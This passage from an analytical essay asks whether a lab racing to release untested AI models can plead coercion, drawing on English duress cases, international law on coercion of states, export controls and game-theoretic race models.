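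The Paos then realised this arrangement protected them against a fall in the price but also deprived them of any rise. They refused to complete the sale unless Lau replaced it with a simple guarantee against a fall. Lau knew Fu Chip could sue them and win, but he feared the delay would shake public confidence in its shares. He took legal advice and decided the risk was small, and he and his brother signed the guarantee. The market slumped, the shares fell to 36 cents, and the Paos claimed almost HK$5.4 million.

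The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, rejected the brothers' plea of duress and said there had been "commercial pressure, but no coercion". It said that pressure is duress only if it coerces a person's will so that they do not truly consent. To decide this, judges should ask whether the person protested, had an alternative, received independent advice, and later tried to escape the contract.

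The Paos' threat to break their contract with Fu Chip was unlawful, but Lau still lost. Lab A's board would be in much the same position as Lau if it took advice on the funder's terms, decided that the untested model would probably be fine, and signed.

*The Travails of Duress*, an article in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, calls the idea of a coerced will a wrong turn and argues that the phrase "serves only to conceal a discretion". Finkelstein made a similar objection about criminal duress, since people who give in to threats usually know exactly what they are doing. Lord Scarman, who delivered the opinion in *Pao On*, said three years later that the classic case of duress is "not the lack of will to submit" but intentional submission. If the victim's state of mind can't distinguish duress from ordinary bargaining, judges have to look at the pressure instead.

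### Judging the demand

Lord Scarman made his later remark in the House of Lords case *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation (Marine)* (1982). In July 1978, a Liberian-registered tanker unloaded at Milford Haven in Wales. Its mostly Asian crew earned far less than the International Transport Workers' Federation demanded, and tugboat crews refused to help the ship leave. After ten days, the owners agreed to pay the federation $80,000 and sign its agreements on pay and conditions. They later sued to recover some of the money. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the dispute about duress concerned $6,480 that the owners had paid into the federation's welfare fund.

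British law protected unions that applied this kind of pressure in disputes about terms of employment. According to the case summary *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*, the majority held that the payment to the welfare fund was unrelated to the crew's terms of employment, so the owners could recover it. Lord Scarman and Lord Brandon dissented. Refusing to move a ship could therefore be legitimate pressure for higher wages but not for a donation.

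Lord Scarman also said, in a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted, that duress can exist "even if the threat is one of lawful action", depending on what the person making the threat demands. Blackmail is the obvious example, because a person may lawfully report a crime to the police but may not demand money from the criminal for keeping quiet. Acting lawfully therefore does not by itself clear a lab of coercion, and the careful rival's better defence is that it has demanded nothing.

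In *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd* (1993), the Court of Appeal considered how far this reasoning extends to business. Gallaher, the only English distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered about £17,000 worth of cigarettes to the wrong CTN warehouse. Thieves took them the day before Gallaher was due to move them. Gallaher wrongly but sincerely believed that CTN had to bear the loss, and said it would give CTN no more credit unless it paid. CTN paid because it thought losing its credit would be worse, then sued to get the money back.

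CTN lost. Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that the two companies were dealing at arm's length, that Gallaher could refuse credit for any reason or none, and that it honestly thought CTN owed the money. He called Gallaher's honest belief "critically important". He thought lawful-act duress would be rare between businesses, but deliberately avoided saying "never". One of the other judges acknowledged that the outcome was uncomfortable, because Gallaher kept money that nobody now thought it was owed.

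### The airline and the travel agent

Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost only flights to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline that flew there directly from Britain. Agents had complained that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012, the airline gave notice that it was ending Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The existing contract allowed the airline to do both. The airline then offered a new contract, on condition that Times Travel give up its claims to past commission. Times Travel signed the new contract and sued the airline two years later.

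The trial judge found that the airline had owed most of the commission but had genuinely believed it did not owe the largest part, a claim worth about £1.2 million. In the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that Times Travel had signed because of the pressure and had no reasonable alternative. All five judges still ruled for the airline, because the pressure was not illegitimate. On Olsaretti's definition, Times Travel may well have signed non-voluntarily, but the contract was binding. So even a lab that could prove its only alternative was bankruptcy might not have a valid claim.

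Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, found that English courts had recognised lawful-act duress in only two situations:

- Someone uses their knowledge of a crime by another person, or by a close relative of that person, to extract a benefit by threatening to report or prosecute it.
- Someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position, and so forces the claimant to give up the claim.

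*Borrelli v Ting* is an example of the second. The former chairman of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to oppose a scheme to raise money for its liquidation, until the liquidators agreed not to pursue him. Lord Hodge did not close the list, but he wanted judges to be very cautious about adding to it. English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against unequal bargaining power, so he thought even a monopolist may drive a hard bargain.

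Lord Burrows agreed that Times Travel should lose, but for a different reason. He thought a demand that someone give up a claim is illegitimate if the party making it has deliberately made the other more vulnerable and does not genuinely believe it has a defence to the claim. The airline had cut Times Travel's ticket allocation, so he thought Times Travel would have won if it had proved that the airline knew it owed the money. He would also have let CTN recover its £17,000 if Gallaher had known that CTN owed nothing. Lord Hodge disagreed on both points.

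Lord Hodge asked why demanding a waiver should be worse than demanding a large sum for entering into a new contract, which everyone accepts is lawful. Lord Burrows replied that a company demanding a high price takes nothing the other side already has, whereas a company demanding a waiver of money it knows it owes is dishonestly getting rid of an existing debt. This is a good answer, and his test is also more precise than asking whether conduct was "reprehensible", although Lord Hodge was right that it is hard to prove what a company believed about a legal dispute. But lower courts must follow the majority.

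### Pressure from the market

Two High Court rulings from early 2026 concern borrowers who blamed a lender for pressure that came from elsewhere. In *GB Europe*, a German company, RMH, had borrowed about €2.5 million to fund a steel-products business. When it failed to repay the loan, it said it had been forced to choose between the lender's terms and collapse. The judge found that RMH had created the urgency itself. The business's previous owner had defaulted on an earlier loan from the same lender because the price of scrap fell, which the judge attributed to geopolitical events rather than to the lender. He also thought RMH could probably have borrowed elsewhere. The company had made payments for 11 months before it first complained of pressure.

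In *Wey Bridging Finance Limited v Adam Wayne Marlow & Anor* (2026), a High Court case, a property developer who owed £1.3 million argued that pressure over an earlier deal had tainted a later loan. The judge applied *Times Travel* and found no illegitimate pressure in either transaction. He described the developer and the lender as well-matched businessmen who each had solicitors. Neither borrower had any witness evidence before the court, so these rulings are weak evidence of how a well-prepared company would do.

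A stronger case involved the ship *Cenk K*. Its owners had agreed to carry a customer's scrap metal to China but hired the ship out to someone else. They promised to find a replacement and pay full compensation, so the customer did not look for another ship. At the last minute, the owners offered a replacement only if the customer waived all its claims. The customer's Chinese buyers were waiting and had already demanded a lower price because of the delay. The owners argued that they were only taking advantage of market forces, but the court rejected this in 2012 because the owners' own breach and misleading promises had left the customer with no choice.

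The customer would have had no such case if a storm had sunk the first ship and the owners had charged a high price for the second. To this extent, English law resembles Zimmerman's view that, of the two penicillin dealers, only the one who caused the shortage coerces the patient.

There are exceptions when someone knowingly exploits a desperate situation that they did not create. In a 1903 salvage case, a tug captain used an emergency to extract an extortionate promise of payment from a ship's captain, and the court drastically reduced the amount. Lord Hodge thought this exception might apply only in maritime law. Courts can also set aside an "unconscionable bargain", usually one in which somebody took advantage of a person who was poor, ill or uneducated. Lord Burrows thought a company's very weak bargaining position could conceivably qualify too. Even under these rules, the complaint is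 about what the other party did with its advantage, and general market conditions are never enough. A lab under pressure from a silent rival also usually has no contract with that rival to cancel.

### When the funder's condition would be illegitimate

The table applies the two views in *Times Travel* to different versions of the funder's condition. Even where the pressure is illegitimate, Lab A would have to prove that the pressure caused it to agree and that it had no reasonable alternative.

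| What the funder does | Lord Hodge's majority | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| Offers new money only if A releases the model by a set date | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Threatens to end payments that it has made for years but does not owe | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Threatens to withhold money it owes unconditionally | Normally illegitimate, as a breach of contract | The same |
| Threatens to report a director's crime unless A agrees to the date | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
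| Says A already owes it an early release, knowing this is false | Legitimate without further misconduct | Probably illegitimate if A depends on the funder |
| Breaks a promise to pay, misleads A about replacement money, then demands that A waive its claim | Illegitimate | Illegitimate if the funder knows it has no defence |

Nozick and Wertheimer disagree about the funder that has always paid without having to. English law follows Wertheimer's view, in which the moral baseline is what the funder owes, since Gallaher was free to withdraw credit that CTN had come to rely on. A funder may also refuse to relax a deadline that A has already agreed to. In a 2020 case published by The National Archives, borrowers pleaded duress because their lender would not extend a deadline without a fee. The court gave judgment for the lender without a trial, according to *Commercial Court finds that defences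 to a claim for sums outstanding*. The law firm MFMac (2021) describes a similar case, in which a borrower in default could not plead duress when his bank threatened to use its legal rights against his property.

If the funder owes A the money, A has a much stronger case. But A might have been able to sue for the payment or borrow against it, and a court would ask, as in *Pao On*, why A gave in instead. It would help if A had objected in writing, looked for other investors, and challenged the condition as soon as it had the money.

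The table omits the danger to the public, which is the main reason to object to the funder's condition. Some judges and scholars have proposed broader tests that might consider this danger. Lord Leggatt suggested asking whether there were reasonable grounds for the demand and whether honest people would think the threat a proper way to support it. A funder that insisted on releasing a dangerous model might well fail this test. Lord Burrows rejected the test as too uncertain for commercial contracts, and Lord Hodge agreed that judges should not generally decide what is socially acceptable in business.

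Many AI companies would bring such a dispute in America, where the law may be more favourable to them. The American Law Institute's influential restatement of contract law treats a threat as improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the recipient. A funder could be at risk under that rule if it used its discretion over the timing of payments to extract a promise it had no right to. The rule would not apply to a new investor naming its terms, since it has no contract with A yet.

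Contract law can count financial threats as duress because, when the plea succeeds, the party that applied illegitimate pressure loses the benefit of its bargain. If A cited the same pressure to excuse harm from an untested model, the loss would fall on people who had pressured no one. The courts in these cases did not decide whether A may pass the loss on to them.

Winning against the funder could even weaken A's excuse, because if A had the right to cancel its promise to release the model early, the promise did not oblige it to go ahead. A would have to explain why it released the model before going to court. It might reply that it would have run out of money before a judge could hear the case, but it would need to show that it had tried to get an urgent hearing or a short-term loan.

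## Coercion of states in treaties, court rulings and practice

A company may be able to cancel a contract it signed under illegitimate financial pressure, but a government usually can't cancel a treaty it signed under similar pressure, because the main rule on coerced treaties covers only force. International judges have also had to decide whether an embargo or a stock of nuclear weapons can amount to coercion. Their answers are the closest thing in law to a ruling on whether one country's AI programme can coerce another into speeding up its own.

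### Treaties signed under pressure

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any State", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The International Court of Justice (1996) noted in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states may defend themselves against an armed attack and that the Security Council may take military action.

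A UN conference applied this ban to treaties in 1969, when it adopted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which came into force in 1980 and has 118 parties. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Under article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening that state's representative.

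Suppose the two labs in the four cases were states, A and B. If A signs a treaty giving up advanced AI because B threatens to bomb its data centres, the treaty is void under article 52. But if A signs the same treaty because B is far ahead, or because B has threatened to stop buying A's exports, article 52 does not void it.

The conference dealt with other kinds of pressure in a separate text, the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. It condemns pressure "in any form" that a state uses to coerce another into concluding a treaty. But the delegates put the declaration in the conference's Final Act rather than the Convention, and it does not make such treaties void. A state that signs a treaty to avoid an embargo can therefore say that the other side wronged it, but the treaty probably still binds it.

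The practical case for the rule is that stronger states bring their economic power to almost every negotiation. If that were enough to void a treaty, weak states could not rely on their treaties either. Bornschein had a similar fear that the very poor would be unable to make binding contracts. The rule may still seem arbitrary, since losing its main export market could hurt a small country more than a minor border raid would.

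In 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2625, a declaration on friendly relations between states. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the declaration bars states from using economic, political or any other measures to coerce another state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages from it. The ban covers any kind of measure, but only when a state is trying to make another give way on something, which State B does not do merely by developing AI.

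### Pressure as a reason for breaking an obligation

The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, cover states that break an obligation and plead that they were under pressure. A government that races ahead in AI may not need such a plea, because it may never have agreed to go slowly. But suppose states A and B have joined a treaty requiring six months of safety tests before any release, and A's government releases a model early.

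Article 18 makes a state responsible if it knowingly coerces another state into an act that would otherwise be wrongful. The drafters meant coercion narrowly. The coerced state must have had no effective choice but to breach its obligation, and making compliance harder or more expensive is not enough. The drafters accepted that serious economic pressure could qualify, but only if it made compliance impossible.

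The coercing state must also have forced the specific act that broke the obligation. In the sabotage case, B demanded that A end its programme, so article 18 would not make B responsible for A's early release. It would not make the silent rivals responsible either, because they demanded nothing.

A First World War dispute shows how hard it can be to prove coercion. Romania destroyed an American company's oil facilities while Germany was preparing to invade. The United States later claimed compensation from Britain, arguing that Britain had compelled its weaker ally to destroy them. Britain replied that it had only offered advice. The two governments disagreed only about whether Britain had compelled Romania, not about whether a state must answer for what it compels another to do.

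Article 24, on distress, covers officials who have no other reasonable way to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care. A typical case is a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. The plea fails if the state itself caused the danger, or if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater one, as when a broken-down nuclear submarine might contaminate the port where it seeks refuge. A minister who released an untested model because another country was ahead would have trouble showing that she had saved anyone, and might well have created a greater danger.

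Necessity, in article 25, is the plea that best fits strategic pressure. Unlike the criminal plea of the same name, it protects the interests of a state rather than a person's life. A state can rely on it only if:

- breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril
- doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole
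- the obligation does not rule out the plea
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

Governments have sometimes had good grounds for pleading necessity. In 1967, after other remedies had failed, Britain bombed a wrecked oil tanker off Cornwall, outside its territorial waters, to burn the oil that threatened its coast. No government protested. But the conditions for the plea are strict because it is easy to abuse. When Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

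Financial difficulty has rarely excused a state from its obligations. The Ottoman Empire once blamed its finances for paying a debt to Russia late. An arbitral tribunal accepted that a state need not destroy itself to keep a promise, but thought that raising six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. A government that said it could not wait for six months of testing would have to show that the delay threatened much more than its growth rate.

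The International Court of Justice applied most of these conditions in 1997, when Hungary tried to justify abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube by citing danger to the environment. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But it held that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity, that Hungary could have dealt with the problem in other ways, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

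State A would face the same difficulties. National security is surely an essential interest, but A would need evidence of a definite peril, and a forecast that B might one day dominate the world would probably not be enough. A would also have to show that nothing else could have protected its security. Working with other states counts as an alternative, even if slower or more expensive, so A would have to explain why it could not negotiate with B. If A had been racing for years, B could reply that A helped create the danger. A small state that entered the race late might escape that objection, because a minor contribution does not defeat the plea. It would still have to show that its untested model did not seriously endanger everyone else.

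### Embargoes and armies in the Nicaragua case

In the 1980s, the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, who were fighting to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua sued, arguing that even the economic measures, taken together, were unlawful intervention.

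In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that coercion "forms the very essence" of prohibited intervention. A state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion to influence choices that another state is entitled to make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The Court found that the United States had backed the contras to coerce Nicaragua on such choices, and held by twelve votes to three that this support was unlawful.

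The Court was, however, "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach of the rule against intervention, although the American government had openly been trying to change Nicaragua's policies. This ruling is the strongest authority for the view that economic pressure is not coercion in law, but its support is limited because the Court gave no reasons and ruled only on the measures before it. A harsher embargo might therefore lead to a different result.

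The embargo was still illegal because it broke a 1956 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries. Either country could end the treaty only by giving a year's notice, and the United States gave notice on the day the embargo began. The Court said a state need not keep trading longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or some other specific duty requires it. English judges took a similar view when Gallaher threatened to withdraw credit.

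The 1956 treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and President Reagan had called Nicaragua's policies an extraordinary threat to national security. The Court was not persuaded, because Nicaragua had followed the same policies for four years and no evidence showed how they had become such a threat by May 1985. It stressed that the treaty referred to what was necessary, not to what a party "considers necessary". A government that cites national security to justify its AI policy may therefore have to prove that the policy is necessary under a treaty with similar wording.

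The United States also complained that Nicaragua was building up its armed forces excessively, and said that this proved its aggressive intent. The Court thought the complaint irrelevant, because international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself, except through rules that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The Court added that this holds for every state. By the same reasoning, a state that builds data centres is probably not violating its neighbours' rights.

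### When having a weapon is a threat

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because a country can frighten others simply by owning them. In the 1996 nuclear weapons proceedings, some governments told the International Court of Justice that possession was itself an unlawful threat.

The International Court of Justice took a narrower view, holding that a threat of force is unlawful whenever the force itself would be. A state may not, for example, threaten force to take territory or to make another country "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Owning nuclear weapons may suggest that a state is prepared to use them, and deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate) works only if the threat is credible. Whether this amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the use the state has in mind. It does if the state would use the weapons against another state's territory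 or independence, or if even a defensive use would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's "very survival" at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the result. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence might claim to be in that position of extreme self-defence. But the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and a research programme is not one.

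*Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I The Legal Framework* uses the word "threat" more broadly, describing deterrence as resting on a tacit threat and the growth of a nuclear stockpile as an implicit one. But it also says that the legal status of nuclear threats remains uncertain. In June 2022, states that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons declared that any threat to use them violates international law.

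On this broader usage, State B might be making an implicit threat if it built AI agents that could shut down State A's power grid. However, the Court's test depends on what use a state has in mind, and this is harder to infer from a data centre than from a missile because B could use the same computers to design drugs, defend its own networks or attack A's. If B announced that it would shut down A's grid unless A changed its foreign policy, its intention would be explicit. B would be coercing A, and if shutting down the grid would count as force, B would also be breaking the Charter.

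The 1986 and 1996 rulings together suggest that a rival's build-up alone is not coercion in law. Neither the United States nor China therefore has a legal complaint about the mere size of the other's AI programme. Either may try to match the other, and needs a legal excuse only if it breaks some other obligation in doing so.

### The case for outlawing economic coercion

Many governments have wanted the law to go further, as the 1969 declaration and resolution 2625 show. The Nicaragua judgment itself gives them some support. The International Court of Justice said that coercion is "particularly obvious" when a state uses force, which implies that a state can also coerce without it. If the rule exists to protect free choices, it should not matter much whether a government gives up its foreign policy because of foreign soldiers or because its only fuel supplier has cut it off.

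It is harder to show that states already accept such a rule as law. The Court explained that a new customary rule needs both settled practice and a belief that the law requires that practice. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution against intervention in 1965, the United States called it "only a statement of political intention". The Court noted that the United States made no such statement about resolution 2625, which repeats the essentials of the 1965 resolution. That helps the governments that want a ban. But the Court did not find that the embargo on Nicaragua, which came 15 years after resolution 2625, broke the rule against intervention.

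The EU has since taken the opposite view. According to the regulation, the passage on economic coercion in resolution 2625 reflects customary law and binds every country that deals with the EU. This is evidence of what the EU and its members believe, but they have an interest in the rule being binding, because it would entitle them to retaliate.

The European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* gives the definition used in the EU regulation known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument. A country outside the EU commits economic coercion when it tries to pressure the EU or a member state into "a particular choice" by applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment.

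The European Union considers such pressure a breach of international law if it is serious enough and aims to make the target do something that it has no duty to do and is entitled to decide for itself. Pressing a country to keep a promise would not qualify. Officials must also consider whether the country applying the pressure has a legitimate cause, such as international peace, human rights or the climate. This test is close to a moralized account of coercion because it depends on what the target owes and whether the demand is proper.

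If the European Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states vote, to confirm the finding. The Council normally decides within eight weeks. The EU then tries to negotiate with the coercing country. If that fails, the EU can restrict trade, investment or services in proportion to the injury. It may also break its own obligations to that country, but only if the coercion was unlawful.

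The table applies these rules to the four cases, with State B also taking the place of the funder.

| What State B does | Threat of force? | Unlawful intervention, on the 1986 ruling? | Economic coercion, on the EU's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops AI carefully and demands nothing | No | No | No |
| Develops AI recklessly and demands nothing | No | No | No |
| Threatens to sabotage A's data centre unless A ends its programme | Yes, if the sabotage would count as force | Probably | No, unless it uses trade or investment |
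| Threatens to cut off A's chips unless A releases a model by a set date | No | Probably not | Yes |

The EU's definition would therefore change the result only if State B makes a demand. A reckless programme might break other rules, such as a duty not to harm neighbouring countries, but that would not make it coercive.

The EU had not used the instrument by October 2026, although it had been available since late 2023, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (中华网, 2026). Attempts to coerce the EU may still have occurred. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will to use it. In GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Schaupp also blames the procedure, because a majority of the Council must agree that coercion is taking place before anyone can propose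 a response. He would let the Commission make that finding.

The EU is meanwhile planning a different tool for competition. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reported that on 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the pressure on European industry had become unsustainable. He promised to present an instrument on 9 December that would let the EU restrict access to its market when its interests require. The Danish newspaper expects it to work as an emergency brake against unfair competition, without waiting for a full investigation. The EU takes economic coercion very seriously, but it seems to be treating competitive pressure as a separate problem.

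### Withholding technology and demanding a change of policy

Export controls are the most direct way governments now put pressure on one another's AI programmes. A state may use them to deny technology to a rival, or offer to relax them if the rival changes its policy. The difference matters because nearly every legal definition of coercion requires something like a demand.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 looks like denial. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese labs had been using such data centres abroad to get around earlier limits on importing chips. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*,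 November 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to these data centres entirely.

The rule sets no condition that China's government could meet to get the chips back, however large the loss, so it is probably not economic coercion of China under the EU's definition. If it were, the United States would say it was acting to protect international security. Under the 1986 ruling, the United States may stop selling chips unless it has promised to keep selling them. Trade agreements might contain such a promise, but breaking it would not by itself make the rule coercive.

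China could object that taking away the means of carrying out a policy interferes with it more than a threat does, since a threat at least leaves the target a choice. Anderson's theory of coercion, which does not require a demand, would support this objection. But if this were a legal rule, any country that kept an important technology to itself could be coercing every country that wanted it.

The rule comes closer to a demand when it affects other parties. A company that runs a data centre in a third country may have to turn away Chinese customers or apply to Washington for a licence. This condition carries a penalty, although it applies to a company and not to a state. If the United States threatened to cut off that country's supply of chips unless its government barred Chinese customers, it would be using trade to obtain a particular policy, which the EU calls economic coercion.

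Licensing also makes it easy for a state that has denied exports to demand something later in return for approving them. Suppose the United States offered to approve more chips if China agreed to slow its AI research. This would be an offer if the baseline included the existing controls, but China would call it a threat because it thinks the controls should not exist. Nozick's slave-owner example involves the same kind of disagreement about the baseline. If China accepted and signed a treaty, article 52 would not make the treaty void, though China could cite the 1969 declaration.

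China also proposed, on 16 October 2026, to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but it exempts already public technology and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft contains no demand that another government change its policy, so it is no more coercive than the American rule, and it seems likely to deny foreigners less.

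Export controls, like a rival's hoarding of chips, slow a country down, so they do not explain why its government would skip safety tests. A government that cuts its tests to catch up has chosen to do so, when it could instead build its own chips, accept a later release or negotiate.

Negotiation is at least possible. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human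 control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

These commitments are loose, and none would require either country to slow down. But they make it harder for either government to plead that racing was the only way to protect itself. That government would have to show that it had proposed a limit on both countries and the other had refused, or that it could not have checked whether the other was complying.

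## Models and experiments on races in which everyone is pressed

Governments that want only to protect themselves can still frighten one another into an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained that much of what a state does for its own security makes other states less secure. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Jervis concluded that the British navy was an "important instrument of coercion" whether or not Britain intended it to be.

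Someone can have such an instrument without using it to coerce anyone, but the security dilemma explains how everyone in a race can be under pressure even when nobody has made a threat.

### Silent pressure and explicit threats

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Schelling described how threats work without asking whether they are wrongful. He thought violence can coerce only if the victim can avoid it by giving in. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that doing it will prevent the harm. Lab A gets no such assurance from a silent rival, Lab B. If A releases its model early, B will keep developing the next one, and A will probably be under the same pressure again within months.

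Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force, which works whatever the victim decides. If B wrecked A's data centre without warning, that would be brute force, because A would have no decision to make. Export controls that set no condition are a much milder example of brute force.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. Deterrence aims to stop someone from starting something, and a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, like a minefield. Compellence aims to make someone act. It needs a deadline, and the threatener usually has to move first. Schelling noted that "coercion" covers both.

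The saboteur is trying to compel Lab A to give up an existing project, and the funder is trying to compel it to release by a set date. One of Schelling's examples is very close to the funder's case. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Schelling called this pressure "nonhostile" but still coercive, and he did not ask whether Truman owed France the supplies. On his usage, a funder that withholds money to get an early release is coercing Lab A even if it owes the lab nothing.

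In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Such a threat would push states to slow down, unlike a rival's silent progress, which pushes them to hurry. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

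Schelling's distinction suggests one difficulty with the proposal. A threat against starting a project is simple to understand, but the leading states have already started, and a state that tells a rival to stop or go back has to say how far. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they think either might take that risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

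### A race between two labs

A simple game shows how silent pressure works and what it depends on. Two labs, A and B, each choose whether to test a new model or skip the tests, without knowing the other's choice. If only one skips, it comes first and gets 100, while the other gets nothing. If they choose the same, they tie and get 50 each. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both test, 4% if one skips and 10% if both skip.

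Lab A's expected result is its share of the prize minus the chance of a catastrophe times A's loss if one happens. For example, if both labs test and A would lose 500 in a catastrophe, A can expect 50 − (0.01 × 500) = 45. The table shows A's results for two sizes of loss, and B's results mirror A's.

| What the labs do | A's share of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | A's result if it counts a cost of 500 | A's result if it counts a cost of 2,000 |
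|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 1% | 45 | 30 |
| A skips, B tests | 100 | 4% | 80 | 20 |
| A tests, B skips | 0 | 4% | −20 | −80 |
| Both skip | 50 | 10% | 0 | −150 |

At a cost of 500, A does better by skipping whatever B does. A gets 80 instead of 45 if B tests, and 0 instead of −20 if B skips. B reasons in the same way, so both skip and get 0, although both could have had 45 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what most people mean when they say that a race forces everyone to hurry.

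If A counts the harm from a catastrophe as 2,000, it does better by testing whatever B does. It gets 30 instead of 20 if B tests, and −80 instead of −150 if B skips. The rival, the prize and the technology are the same as before, and only the harm A counts has changed. Suppose a catastrophe would harm A by 500 and the public by far more. A will conclude that it has to skip the tests if it considers only its own loss, but that it should run them if it also counts 1,500 of the public's loss. So whether A is "forced" depends partly on how much it cares about other people.

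Even if companies have to put their own survival first, a government can change what they stand to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work). It describes a "suicide region" where competition leads firms to deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability would discourage them from doing so.

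If A counts a cost between about 833 and 1,667, it does better by doing the opposite of B. At a cost of 1,200, for example, A does better by skipping testing when B tests (52 against 38) and by testing when B skips it (−48 against −70). If B skips testing, A therefore has more reason to test, because a second untested model would add so much danger.

A's decision matters more when B skips testing, whichever losses A counts. Skipping by A raises the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points if B tests and by six if B skips. A therefore can't say that the harm would happen anyway. This conclusion depends on the numbers. If one untested model were nearly as dangerous as two, A's testing would barely reduce the risk when B skips.

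Olsaretti's test requires that A had no acceptable alternative, and the game does not establish this either. It ranks A's options but does not show how bad the worse one is. Skipping would still be A's better reply if it gained A one unit instead of 20 or 35, and forgoing a gain that small would not make the alternative unacceptable.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, and warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers in their tables. They then dispute that case, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. Another critique, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, such as the probability of doom. This is sensible because people who agree on the rules of the game can still disagree about whether it is a dilemma if their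 estimates differ.

### Models with more firms

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team can gain speed by giving up safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Each team has a reason to cut its safety a little to improve its chances, which encourages the others to do the same. The model also includes how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. A team that minds very little has little reason to take risks, so some of the pressure comes from the teams' feelings about one another.

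*Information Hazards in AI Races* presents a later model in which a race is usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, if a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. A lab that learns its rival's capabilities may take more risks if the two are level, but may give up if it is far behind.

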